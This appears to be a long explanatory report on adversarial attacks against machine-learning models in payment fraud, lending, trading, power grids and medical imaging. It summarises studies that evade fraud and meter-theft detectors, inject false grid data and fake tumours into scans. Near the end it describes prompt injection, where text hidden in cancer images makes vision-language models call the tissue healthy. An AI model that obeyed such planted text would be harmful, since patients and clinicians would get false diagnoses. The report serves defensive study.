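A thief usually learns within seconds whether a card payment went through. The payment company may wait months for the customer's complaint, so its model learns much more slowly. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a study with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes bursts of fraud that can cause losses before the model is next retrained. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system used by Amazon that assumes fraudsters will respond to its past decisions.

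### What the official totals leave out

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, the latest year with an official total, according to the EBA (2025), the EU's banking authority. The 2024 total was about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Summaries of the underlying report give different totals for bank transfer fraud. FinTech Global's *Payment fraud hits €4.2bn as criminals adapt to SCA* gives €2.2 billion, and A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* gives €2.5 billion. Both put card fraud at about €1.3 billion.

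The report by the ECB and EBA (ECB, 2025) breaks the total down by means of payment and by country, but it does not separate fraud that deceived a model from fraud that no model examined or that a model would have missed anyway. Large losses also do not always involve an evasive input. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on transfers, largely because scammers had talked them into making the payments themselves. In those cases the account, the device and the person were genuine, and the scammer had deceived the customer rather than the bank's software.

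### Why a payment is harder to alter than a picture

A thief paying from another person's account has less control over the model's input than someone altering a digital picture, who can change every pixel. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* that the thief fully controls only the amount and the time. The money has to go to an account the thief can use, and most of the model's features depend on what the customer did earlier.

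Suppose a customer has made six payments this month, totalling €600, and a thief adds one of €900, which raises the monthly total to €1,500 and the average to €214. A gradient method might find that the model would accept a €900 payment if the monthly average were €120, but the thief can't create that combination of features with a single payment.

A thief can't practice on the real system without committing fraud, and a declined payment may get the card or account blocked. But a fraudulent payment is easier to disguise than an altered picture in one way. It doesn't have to look normal to a person, because investigators review only the most suspicious payments.

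### Laboratory attacks on bank models

Carminati and colleagues designed an attack around these limits. They assumed that malware or phishing had given the attacker control of a customer's account and a view of one month's payments. The attacker trains a substitute model on old bank data, tests payments of different amounts and times on it, and sends only those it accepts.

The researchers tested this on records from 2014 and 2015 for about 58,000 customers. The bank's data contained no known fraud, so they added artificial frauds for training. They attacked six detectors, including Banksealer, which the bank was using at the time. Each detector flagged the most suspicious 1% of payments. The table shows attempts to take five payments of €15,000 from each of 320 customers. In the first three columns of results, the attacker knew nothing about the detector but had older records from the same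 bank.

| Detector | Payments that passed | Attacks detected | Money taken | Money taken with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 62% | 68% | €8.1m | €7.7m |
| Neural network | 88% | 22% | €14.0m | €18.2m |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 87% | 26% | €13.4m | €17.6m |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 98% | 5% | €16.2m | €23.2m |
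| Hybrid that learns from analysts' feedback | 84% | 36% | €11.8m | €6.6m |
| Banksealer | 75% | 26% | €11.7m | €5.3m |

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could test payments on a perfect copy before sending them, and was never caught. But the copy rejected many of those payments, so against three of the six detectors this attacker stole less money than attackers who knew less. Partial knowledge, such as how the bank computed its features, made little difference.

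Splitting the sum did not help the attacker much. With 20 payments of €2,500 per customer, 63% got past the random forest, about the same share as with five large payments. But more payments meant more chances to be caught, so the detection rate rose from 68% to 93%.

The amounts probably overstate what a real attacker could take, because they include every payment that passed, even those made after the detector had flagged another and the bank might have blocked the account. Some of the detectors were also weak. In a validation test, logistic regression found 46% of the ordinary frauds and Banksealer, with the bank's own settings, found only 11.5%, so evading them took little skill. Carminati and colleagues thought the attack impractical against a random forest, given the risk of arrest and the difficulty of obtaining bank records.

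Lunghi and colleagues designed an attack that doesn't need those records. It starts without any data and learns from whether each payment passes, so it has to attempt real payments to improve. They tested it on simulated card payments and gave the attacker no access to features based on the customer's or the shop's history. Across 4,000 attempts, an average of 28% got past a random forest. The same model missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so the attacker gained fairly little from so many attempts. Against a neural network, the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

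The two models had caught almost the same share of ordinary fraud, 82% and 81%, so a bank that compared them only on past cases would have had no reason to prefer the random forest. But neither result shows how a bank's full system would respond, because the test system had only one simple rule against extreme values and did not block cards after declining a payment.

There are few such studies, partly because confidentiality stops banks from sharing results, as *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out. Ant's live trial suggests that a better ordinary model can also reduce losses considerably. From June to October 2026, its newest model, which was trained without adversarial examples, had a loss rate 37.9% below the older one's, although some complaints had not yet come in.

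### Loans: gaming a score and improving it

Loan applicants supply part of the model's input. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the fields of an application by who controls them. Borrowers can influence the stated income, purpose, amount and term, but they can't edit a credit bureau's records. The fields also have to agree with one another. For example, a $10,000 loan at 12% a year over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about $332, and a lender's software could reject an application that gives a different figure.

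The researchers attacked a neural network trained on loans from the US online lender Lending Club. A gradient attack that ignored the rules for a valid application produced an average of 3.7 applications that were valid and changed the model's answer. When the attack corrected the instalment after each step and left the lender's own fields unchanged, the average rose to 2,832. Testers who used only the first attack and discarded its invalid results would have thought the model safe.

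Online card payments gave the opposite result. The attack produced about 94 valid changes when it only had to keep the categories in each record consistent, but four when it also had to leave unchanged the fields a thief can't alter. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the features the model relies on overlap with those the attacker controls. Training the loan model on altered applications also helped, and the retrained model ranked bad loans about as well under attack as the original did when it wasn't attacked.

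Some of the changed answers counted in these numbers may have gone from approval to refusal, which no applicant wants. The experiment also leaves out checks such as a request for payslips, which would stop a borrower from inventing an income. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer loans, acknowledges that its attacks also leave out such checks and don't account for borrowers' incentives.

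An applicant can also raise a score honestly. Paying off a credit card leaves more money for the next loan, so the applicant is more likely to repay. Overstating income changes the score but not the risk, and fits the definition of evasion. Some applicants instead move money or debt around before applying. They might move a card balance to a relative's account for a few days, or borrow from a friend to make their savings look larger. Every figure in the application is then correct, but repayment is no more likely than before.

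If enough risky borrowers make themselves look like safe ones, the safe ones pay higher interest. Suppose 1,000 applicants with low card balances default at a rate of 4%, and 500 riskier applicants, who default at a rate of 10%, learn to look the same. The combined group defaults at a rate of 6%. A lender that adjusts its interest rates to match will charge the original 1,000 more, although their own risk hasn't changed.

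The FSB reports that lenders are adding other kinds of data, such as payment behaviour and cash flow. A year of cash flow is harder to fake than a number on a form, if the lender gets it from the applicant's bank. At one bank in the FSB's report, generative AI extracts figures from small firms' financial documents and drafts a credit proposal in 15 minutes instead of more than a day. People still approve the loans, but an applicant could hide instructions for the AI in a document, as some researchers did in their manuscripts.

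### Trading: false orders and a false tweet

Trading programs react to orders and news, so someone can deceive them by placing a false order or publishing a false story. In spoofing, a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to create a false impression of supply or demand. Michael Coscia, a US commodities trader, was the first person convicted under the criminal ban on spoofing that Congress passed in 2010.

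In 2011, Coscia used software that placed a small order to sell and large orders to buy, at prices that rose towards the selling price. Other traders took the large orders for real demand and paid more, the small order went through, and the software cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. It then did the reverse to buy back at a lower price. Coscia made about $1.4 million in less than three months, and in 2016 a court in Chicago sentenced him to three years in prison.

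Some of the firms that Coscia deceived also traded by computer. His conviction depended on his intent to cancel the orders, not on how the other firms' software worked. A fixed rule that raises a bid when large buy orders arrive would have been as easy to exploit as a learned model. The case therefore shows that people have deceived automated traders for money, but it is not a documented attack on machine learning.

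The role of learned models is even less clear in the best-known case of false news. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones share index fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly after denials. No public account has established how many of the sales came from software, let alone from a learned model. Many commentators blamed programs that scan the news for alarming words, but people read the tweet too.

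A model that classified the message as very bad news would have been right about the text. The mistake was trusting the account, much as ID.me accepted forged licences while its face match worked correctly. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility, and nobody has shown that it made money from the fall. The FSB now lists sentiment analysis of text among the common uses of AI in trading, so a similar message would probably reach more machine learning models today.

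### What supervisors require and who pays for errors

Supervisors have so far said more about AI in general than about evasion. In June 2026, the FSB put 12 non-binding recommended practices out for comment, including testing and monitoring models in proportion to their risk, keeping effective human oversight, and adding AI-related attacks to cyber security exercises. The Bank of England and its supervisory arm have made AI a priority for 2026, mainly through closer questioning of firms, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

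The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation and mentions adversarial examples by name. Models that score a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but the Act exempts financial fraud-detection models, which criminals try to evade every day. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them. Neither the Act nor the Financial Stability Board (FSB) sets a maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

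The cost of a wrong answer falls on different people, depending on the decision and the direction of the error:

| Decision | Cost of a wrong acceptance | Cost of a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The card issuer or the shop usually loses the money | The shop may lose a sale, and the customer has to find another way to pay |
| Bank transfer | The customer often loses the money | The customer's payment arrives late or not at all |
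| Loan | The lender loses the unpaid debt, and other borrowers may pay higher interest | The applicant goes without or borrows elsewhere at a higher price |
| Trade based on false orders or news | The trading firm or its investors buy or sell at a bad price | The firm misses a profitable trade |

If customers bear 85% of transfer losses, a bank that enters only its own losses in the break-even formula will count at most €15 of every €100 stolen, so it will undervalue a robust model.

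## Energy: grid measurements, demand forecasts and electricity theft

As in finance, a wrong answer in an electricity grid can cost somebody money, but it could also leave a region without power. Researchers have built learned models to spot false grid readings, forecast demand, and find customers who tamper with their meters. However, the standard check on grid readings is a statistical test rather than a learned model.

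### How a control centre checks its readings

A grid operator can't directly measure everything it needs to know, so a computer at the control centre works out the state of the grid from the readings of meters on power lines and at substations. The state is mainly the voltage at each bus, a point where lines meet. Operators use it to judge, for example, whether the grid would survive the failure of a generator.

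In a simplified linear version, the readings depend on the state as follows:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state and e is the measurement error. H is a matrix determined by the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. There are more meters than unknowns, so the readings never agree perfectly. The software calculates the estimate x̂ that fits them best and the residual, ||z − Hx̂||, which is the distance between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. A broken meter's readings don't fit with the others, which makes the residual large. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

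If the meter errors follow a normal distribution, the squared residual, measured in units of the typical error, follows a chi-square distribution. The operator chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 5%, and uses this distribution to calculate the threshold.

Suppose three parallel lines join two substations. The only unknown, x, is the difference in voltage angle between the substations, which drives the flow of power. Lines 2 and 3 each carry twice as much power as line 1, so H = (1, 2, 2). If each meter has a typical error of one unit, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 2.45. The true value of x is 10.

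| | Readings | Estimate x̂ | Readings the estimate implies | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 10, 21, 19 | 10 | 10, 20, 20 | 1.41 |
| Attacker adds 9 to meter 1 | 19, 21, 19 | 11 | 11, 22, 22 | 8.60 |
| Attacker adds 5, 10 and 10 | 15, 31, 29 | 15 | 15, 30, 30 | 1.41 |

The first attack sets off the alarm. The second raises the estimate by half without changing the residual, because the attacker changed the readings in the same proportions as a real change in x would.

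Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works in general. If the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings z, for any c, the estimate x̂ becomes x̂ + c. The difference between the actual and implied readings is then z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as before. The altered readings still pass because the test checks only whether readings are consistent with some state of the grid.

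On a simulated test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed to alter only 10 meters to shift the estimate of one chosen state variable by a chosen amount. But the attacker has to control the right meters and know H, the matrix that relates the grid's state to its meter readings. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that a grid's configuration is generally hard to obtain.

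### Learned detectors of false data

Tampered readings that pass the residual test may still describe an unlikely situation, such as heavy demand in an office district at night. Researchers therefore proposed neural networks that learn to distinguish normal readings from tampered ones. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) explains how an attacker can also evade such a network. The attacker starts with a change of the form Hc and uses the network's gradient to adjust c until the network classifies the readings as normal. The total change always keeps the form Hc, so the residual test still can't detect it.

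That method assumes an attacker who knows both the grid and the detector. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows neither but controls some of the sensors and has their past readings. A program learns from those readings roughly how power flows and voltages move together, then generates false readings that fit the pattern.

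The researchers tested the attack on a simulated 300-bus grid with sensors at 87 buses. The hourly demand totals were real data from the US grid operator PJM, but the researchers invented how that demand was split between buses. On average, the false readings evaded ten learned detectors 84% of the time and the residual test 83% of the time. An attacker controlling nine of the 87 sensors could still evade the learned detectors 82% of the time, although the researchers had trained those detectors on examples of this attack.

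The best detector also checked how well the readings obeyed the laws of power flow. The new attack still evaded it 74% of the time, but seven older attacks evaded it only about 2% of the time on average. Adding a physics check therefore seems to help a great deal against attackers who ignore physics.

An attack that has to continue for many hours is easier to detect than one that lasts a single hour. The detectors missed 84% of attacked hours and flagged about 16%, compared with 5% of normal hours. Over a full day, an attack would set off about four alarms, compared with one on an ordinary day, so an operator who looked for clusters of alarms might notice it. The false readings distorted the operator's estimate of where people were using power by an average of 22% of total demand. The study did not simulate whether this would cause a blackout.

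Operators can protect selected sensors with encrypted, tamper-proof hardware. In the three-line example, protecting meter 1 alone would expose the second attack, because adding 10 to each of the other two readings produces a residual of 4.9. Operators can also install phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, to verify parts of the estimate. Both defenses require expensive equipment.

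Chen and colleagues propose a defense that makes the attacker's knowledge go out of date. The operator replaces a single detector with a changing group of networks that vote, and changes the electrical properties of some lines every few hours, which changes H. On simulated test grids, the voting networks detected up to 94.2% of attacks designed to evade a single network, and the two defenses together detected more than 99%. However, altering the lines makes the grid more expensive to run.

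### Small errors in temperature, large errors in demand

Some power stations take hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which ones they will need. They rely on demand forecasts, which depend heavily on temperature. The temperature data often comes from outside weather services, so an attacker may be able to change a forecast without breaking into the grid.

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether small changes to temperature inputs could distort demand forecasts, using real Swiss demand data from 2015 to 2017. They trained three kinds of neural networks, whose forecasts were off by 1.5% to 1.7% on average. They then changed the temperatures by at most 4°F (about 2°C), searching for the most damaging changes with either a substitute model or queries to the forecasting model. The average error rose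 to between 9% and 13%.

If the forecast is too low, the operator starts too few power stations. In a ten-week simulation, the attacks forced the operator to cut off some customers on 27% or 31% of days, depending on the method. This result is much weaker evidence than the forecast errors, because the researchers invented the power system, which had seven generators, no transmission lines and a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. A real operator would see demand running above the forecast during the day and could start fast-starting plants or import electricity.

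A grid has less room for error when it is recovering from a blackout. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated restarting a local network of 123 buses in four sections. The plan for each section uses demand forecasts based on the previous 72 hours. Altering four to eight weather values made the plan fail in three of the four sections. In the worst case, 81% of the section's demand remained without power.

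In that section, however, actual demand was 2,844 kilowatts and the altered forecast was 2,822, a difference of less than 1%. The unaltered Swiss forecasts had larger errors. A plan with so little spare capacity could fail even without an attack. The researchers suggest keeping more flexible generation in reserve for the later stages, which would help with or without an attacker.

A bad forecast doesn't always lead to a bad decision. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) uses real German market data to study factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. Kortmann and Cramer altered the inputs to a price-forecasting model, trying to make expensive hours look cheap. When the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, the factories kept about 90% of their gains from flexible production,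 even though the attacker knew the whole forecasting model.

An attacker might also interfere before the weather service issues its forecast. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that carefully altered weather observations can change AI models' predictions of extreme weather. Operators can compare forecasts from several weather services with readings from their own thermometers, which would expose a consistent difference of a few degrees. They could also train a robust forecasting model, but Kortmann and Cramer cite studies of solar and wind forecasting in which this made ordinary forecasts less accurate.

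### Meter tampering and theft detectors

Unlike attacks on forecasts, meter tampering is an established crime. In 2009, a utility in Puerto Rico asked the FBI for help with widespread theft involving its new smart meters. According to an FBI bulletin that the journalist Brian Krebs reported on in 2012, utility employees and former employees of the manufacturer were suspected of altering meters for cash, charging $300 to $1,000 for a home and about $3,000 for a business. The FBI estimated that the losses could reach $400 million a year. *SearchFromFree* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2020) cites a 2013 press estimate that up to $6 billion of electricity is stolen in the United States each year, or 1% to 3% of utilities' revenue.

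These thieves made the meter record less electricity than the customer used. Nothing in the Puerto Rico account suggests that they also had to evade a learned model. Such models flag suspicious patterns in the readings, so a thief trying to evade one would lower the bill as far as possible without being flagged.

Li and colleagues designed an algorithm that generates false meter readings for an electricity thief. It starts with a day of almost no consumption and changes the 48 half-hourly readings until the thief's own model classifies them as normal. The thief then reports those readings to the utility. The researchers used real readings from more than 5,000 Irish customers but simulated the thefts because they had no data on real ones. The following results are for a thief who can't see the utility's model. Real consumption averaged 32 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day.

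| Utility's model | Accuracy before the attack | False readings detected | Average consumption reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 86.9% | 0% | 0.75 kWh |
| Recurrent network | 97.5% | 21% | 0.28 kWh |
| Convolutional network | 93.5% | 31% | 1.59 kWh |

A thief who used the cruder method of reducing every reading by the same percentage had to report more than 20 kWh a day to evade detection about two thirds of the time. The algorithm therefore lets a thief pay almost nothing for electricity, instead of saving about a third. A companion study, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI* (2020), also got extremely low readings past three types of neural networks trained on real meter data.

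The models in the table classified each day's consumption separately. A simple rule that compared a customer's consumption with the previous month's would flag a drop from 32 kWh to less than 2. Utilities can also install a meter on the transformer that supplies a street and compare its total with the sum of the customers' readings. This reveals missing electricity even when every customer's reading looks normal, although the utility still has to find out which customer took it.

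Such checks are useful even if no thief tries to evade the detector. The recurrent network, the most accurate of the three, wrongly flagged 2.6% of days without theft. At that rate, a city with a million meters would have about 26,000 false alarms a day, far more than inspectors could follow up.

### What attackers have done to power systems

The best-known attacks on a grid took place in Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers took over operators' computers at three regional power companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later, malware sent commands to breakers at a substation near Kyiv and cut power to part of the city for about an hour. Public investigations of both attacks describe stolen access and direct commands, and report no role for a machine learning model.

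There have been many attacks since, with various aims:

- **Disruption.** In August 2026, suspected Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days, as Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, reports. Power Technology's *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* (2026) describes it as an unnamed small generator and attributes the story to British newspapers.
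- **Money.** In October 2026, an intrusion disrupted billing and telephones at an electricity cooperative in Colorado. A ransomware group said it had stolen data and threatened further disruption, according to DysruptionHub's *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (2026).
- **Propaganda.** In December 2026, hackers replaced the home page of Kyiv's electricity distributor with a propaganda image. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*, notes that Russian strikes had caused the outages themselves.

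Hackers have also targeted US power companies in longer campaigns. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes one that lasted for years. In December 2026, *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers* (Geller, 2026) reported a new campaign by a group that experts blame for earlier attacks on water utilities.

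There is no public evidence that anyone evaded a learned model in any of these cases. Little is known about the attackers' methods in the most recent ones. The closest case to an attack on a forecast is from 2018, when hackers targeted a major US provider of demand forecasts. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions the attack in one line and does not indicate that the hackers altered a forecast.

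### Would an intruder need to fool a model?

An intruder who can change a substation's readings often has easier ways to cause damage. The device that sends readings to the control centre usually also carries out the centre's commands, so an intruder who controls it may be able to open a breaker directly, as the attackers in Ukraine did. Calculating a false state that passes two kinds of tests takes more work, and its effect depends on how the operator reacts.

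This argument has exceptions. Some intruders can change readings but can't send commands. Others may want to hide what they are doing. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, played back recordings of normal readings to the operators during the sabotage. Stuxnet had no learned model to evade, but its makers still considered false readings worth the effort. The argument is also weaker for demand forecasts, because someone who tampers with a weather feed may have no access to the grid.

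Mohammad (2018) argues in *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* that an attacker could also profit from false readings by placing bids and then making lines appear congested, which changes local electricity prices. This attack would require far more knowledge and access than altering a home meter.

Past behaviour is a better guide to the risk of theft than to the risk of sabotage. Theft pays a modest amount every month, so many people try it and keep doing it. A utility can inspect a random sample of meters, estimate how common theft is and use the result in the break-even formula. A saboteur may care little about profit and may wait years for a war or political crisis. To use the formula for sabotage, the operator must estimate the probability of a very rare event and the cost of a very large loss, without good data on either.

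The blackout of August 2003, which was not an attack, suggests how much an attack could cost. Liu and colleagues report that it affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Their paper appeared 17 years ago, and no blackout since then has been publicly traced to the kind of false data they described. But even if the chance of such an attack were 16% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 17 years. At that rate, attacks as costly as the 2003 blackout would cost the United States an average of $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion a year.

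The 16% is an upper limit, and the true figure may be close to zero. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is unlikely for sabotage. A clean record in peacetime is weak evidence of what a hostile government would do in a war.

Operators can limit the damage from an attack without knowing how likely one is. They commonly run the grid so that it can survive losing any one major component, which also helps if an attacker causes the loss. The grid's size helps too. After attacks on Germany's grid in September 2026, the energy researcher Martin Braun told The Insider that attackers could cause long regional outages but would find a lasting nationwide blackout far harder (*Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany*, 2026). Manual control is another safeguard, and Ukrainian crews used it in 2015 to restore power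 by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

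## Healthcare: billing, diagnosis and who would gain from an error

The people with the clearest reason to make a medical model give a wrong answer would do it for money, though the error could also harm a patient. In the United States, the diagnosis largely determines what an insurer pays. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* that this gives several parties in health care a motive to attack models. They were describing a risk that they expected but no one had observed. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre with two co-authors on the article, wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild".

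### Who would gain from a different diagnosis

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, explains how such fraud might work. In one example, a dermatologist earns a fee for each operation, and an insurer tries to prevent unnecessary surgery by requiring a model to confirm from a photograph that a mole is dangerous. The dermatologist could then alter photographs of harmless moles so that the model classified them all as dangerous. Unnecessary surgery for money does happen. A Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unneeded procedures.

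An insurer might want a model to miss a diagnosis. If it had to pay for eye surgery whenever a model found diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, it could alter images of mild cases so that fewer patients qualified. A drug company might alter scans from a clinical trial if a regulator let a model measure the tumours. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that cancer drugs had earned a median of $1.67 billion four years after approval.

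The dermatologist has the easiest task, because they take the photograph and can change it before anyone else sees it. Sending a picture of another person's melanoma would be simpler, but an insurer could catch this by comparing the image with the patient's earlier ones or searching for pictures it has received before, since skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarial example would pass both checks because it is still a picture of the right patient. The dermatologist could also pick borderline moles, on which specialists disagree, so that a human reviewer would find it hard to prove the model wrong.

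Financial incentives can also keep an accurate model out of use, even without an attack. In *Health Care Professionals and Data Scientists' Perspectives on a Machine Learning System*, a data scientist in Portugal pointed out that hospitals there are paid for each admission, so a model that halved admissions would reduce their income. This is one person's view, but security measures would not change such an incentive.

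### The 2018 experiments and what followed

Finlayson and colleagues retrained a standard image network on public data to build three models: one to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, one to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in skin photographs. One attack altered the whole image with changes too small to see. The other added a conspicuous patch that works on any image.

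| Accuracy of the model | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, computed on the model itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, transferred from a substitute | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, computed on the model itself | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, transferred from a substitute | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

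The transferred attacks had favourable conditions because the substitute model had the same design as the target. Finlayson and colleagues call these black-box attacks, although an attacker who knows the design has partial knowledge of the model. They consider such knowledge realistic in medicine, where most published image models start from the same few public networks. Success rates were much lower when Richards and colleagues also varied how much training data the attacker and victim had in common.

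Anyone who looked at the image would notice the patch, but an automated system may process images without anyone looking at them. An eye doctor could also attach the patch to the camera lens. The patch would then appear in the original photograph, so a check for later changes to the file would not detect it.

Later tests found similar weaknesses in other kinds of scan. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites experiments in which brightness changes of 0.004 reduced model accuracy to 6.4% on MRI scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 25.6% on CT scans. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. According to the review, training on adversarial examples helps but rarely restores the original accuracy.

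Researchers now attack general-purpose models that read both images and text. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), altered medical images led OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a wrong diagnosis in 61% of cases. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes an attack that changes the background of a scan to draw the model's attention away from the diseased area. The attacker works on public substitute models and needs few or no queries to the target. Both are laboratory demonstrations. GPT-4.1 is an older general model that the researchers prompted to act like a radiologist. A hospital product might process the image differently or have a doctor check the answer.

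### Fake tumours in genuine scans

An invisible change fools only the model, so a radiologist looking at the same image would still see the correct diagnosis. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack meant to deceive the radiologist too. The program cuts a small cube out of a CT scan of the lungs and blanks the centre. One neural network fills the gap with a tumour, or another fills it with healthy-looking tissue. The program then adds noise similar to the scanner's and pastes the cube back. Each network took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card.

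Three radiologists with two to seven years' experience read 80 scans without knowing that some had been tampered with. The researchers had added cancer to 30 of the scans, removed it from another 30 and left 20 unaltered. After learning about the attack, the radiologists read 20 more scans, including five with cancer added and five with cancer removed. The researchers also ran the scans through a model that had won a $1 million contest in lung cancer screening.

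| Share of altered scans misdiagnosed | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, unaware of the attack | 99% | 94% |
| Radiologists, after a warning | 60% | 87% |
| Screening model | 100% | 100% |

The paper's detailed counts for the first 80 scans give lower figures for removed cancers, 90% for the radiologists and 87% for the model. The figures after the warning come from only 15 readings of each kind, but the radiologists clearly could not reliably spot the tampering by eye, and the warning also led them to mistake real findings for fakes. They thought about a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

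An attacker has to reach the scan after the scanner produces it and before the radiologist opens it. Mirsky and colleagues tested this step too, in a covert exercise at a working hospital. They connected a small device to a CT scanner's network and used it to intercept and change scans. Hospitals often leave this internal traffic unencrypted, partly because old equipment doesn't support encryption. The researchers also found 842 image archives that anyone could reach over the internet.

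The screening model arguably classified the pictures it received correctly, much as the face match in the ID.me case correctly matched the attacker's face. The altered scan contains something that looks like a tumour, and a robust model would report it too. The better defence is to check that the scan hasn't changed. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices store a hash, a short code computed from the file, as soon as they create an image. If someone changes the image later, its hash won't match the stored one.

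The results for mammograms were more mixed. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained a breast cancer model on images from 1,284 women, then used generative networks to add or remove signs of cancer. The model had classified 363 of 438 test images correctly, and the altered versions changed its answer for 251 of those (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer changed the answer in 42 of 44 cases, and adding them did so in 209 of 319.

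Five breast radiologists shown a mix of real and altered mammograms spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Training had uneven effects, and two of the five became worse at recognising real images after studying 100 of them next to their altered versions. The radiologists judged each image alone, whereas in a clinic they could also consult the patient's history and earlier mammograms. As in the CT study, the attacker would need access to the stored or transmitted files.

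### X-rays from a public image generator

A fraudster can now fake an X-ray without training a network. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test with 264 X-rays, half of them generated, some by ChatGPT. When 17 radiologists rated the quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing the study's purpose, 41% noticed that some images were artificial. After the researchers told them that some were fake, they sorted real from fake with 75% accuracy on average. Four language models scored between 57% and 85%.

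Fake X-rays are harder to spot when the generator starts from a real one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used two commercial image generators to make X-rays showing four diseases. Four radiologists recognised 56% of the images generated from a written description alone, but only 34% of those generated from a description and a healthy person's X-ray. They also flagged 7.6% of real X-rays as fake. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake, radiologists with these error rates would wrongly flag about 170 real ones for every fake they caught.

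These two studies measured whether readers could recognise a fake, not whether a diagnostic model would misjudge it. They are most relevant to fraud in which the criminal supplies the evidence. Mickael Tordjman, who led the first study, gives the example of a lawsuit over a fabricated fracture. The criminal would need an image generator and someone willing to accept the picture, but would not need access to a hospital.

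### False text on scans and surgical video

Models that read both images and text will read any words in a picture, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a scan. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this with 18 images of confirmed and fairly obvious cancers, including CT scans, photographs of skin and microscope slides. The added text told the model to name the organ but describe it as healthy. In some versions the text was tiny or nearly the same colour as the background. The researchers made 594 attacks, some of which put the instruction in the accompanying text or in a preceding image.

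| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

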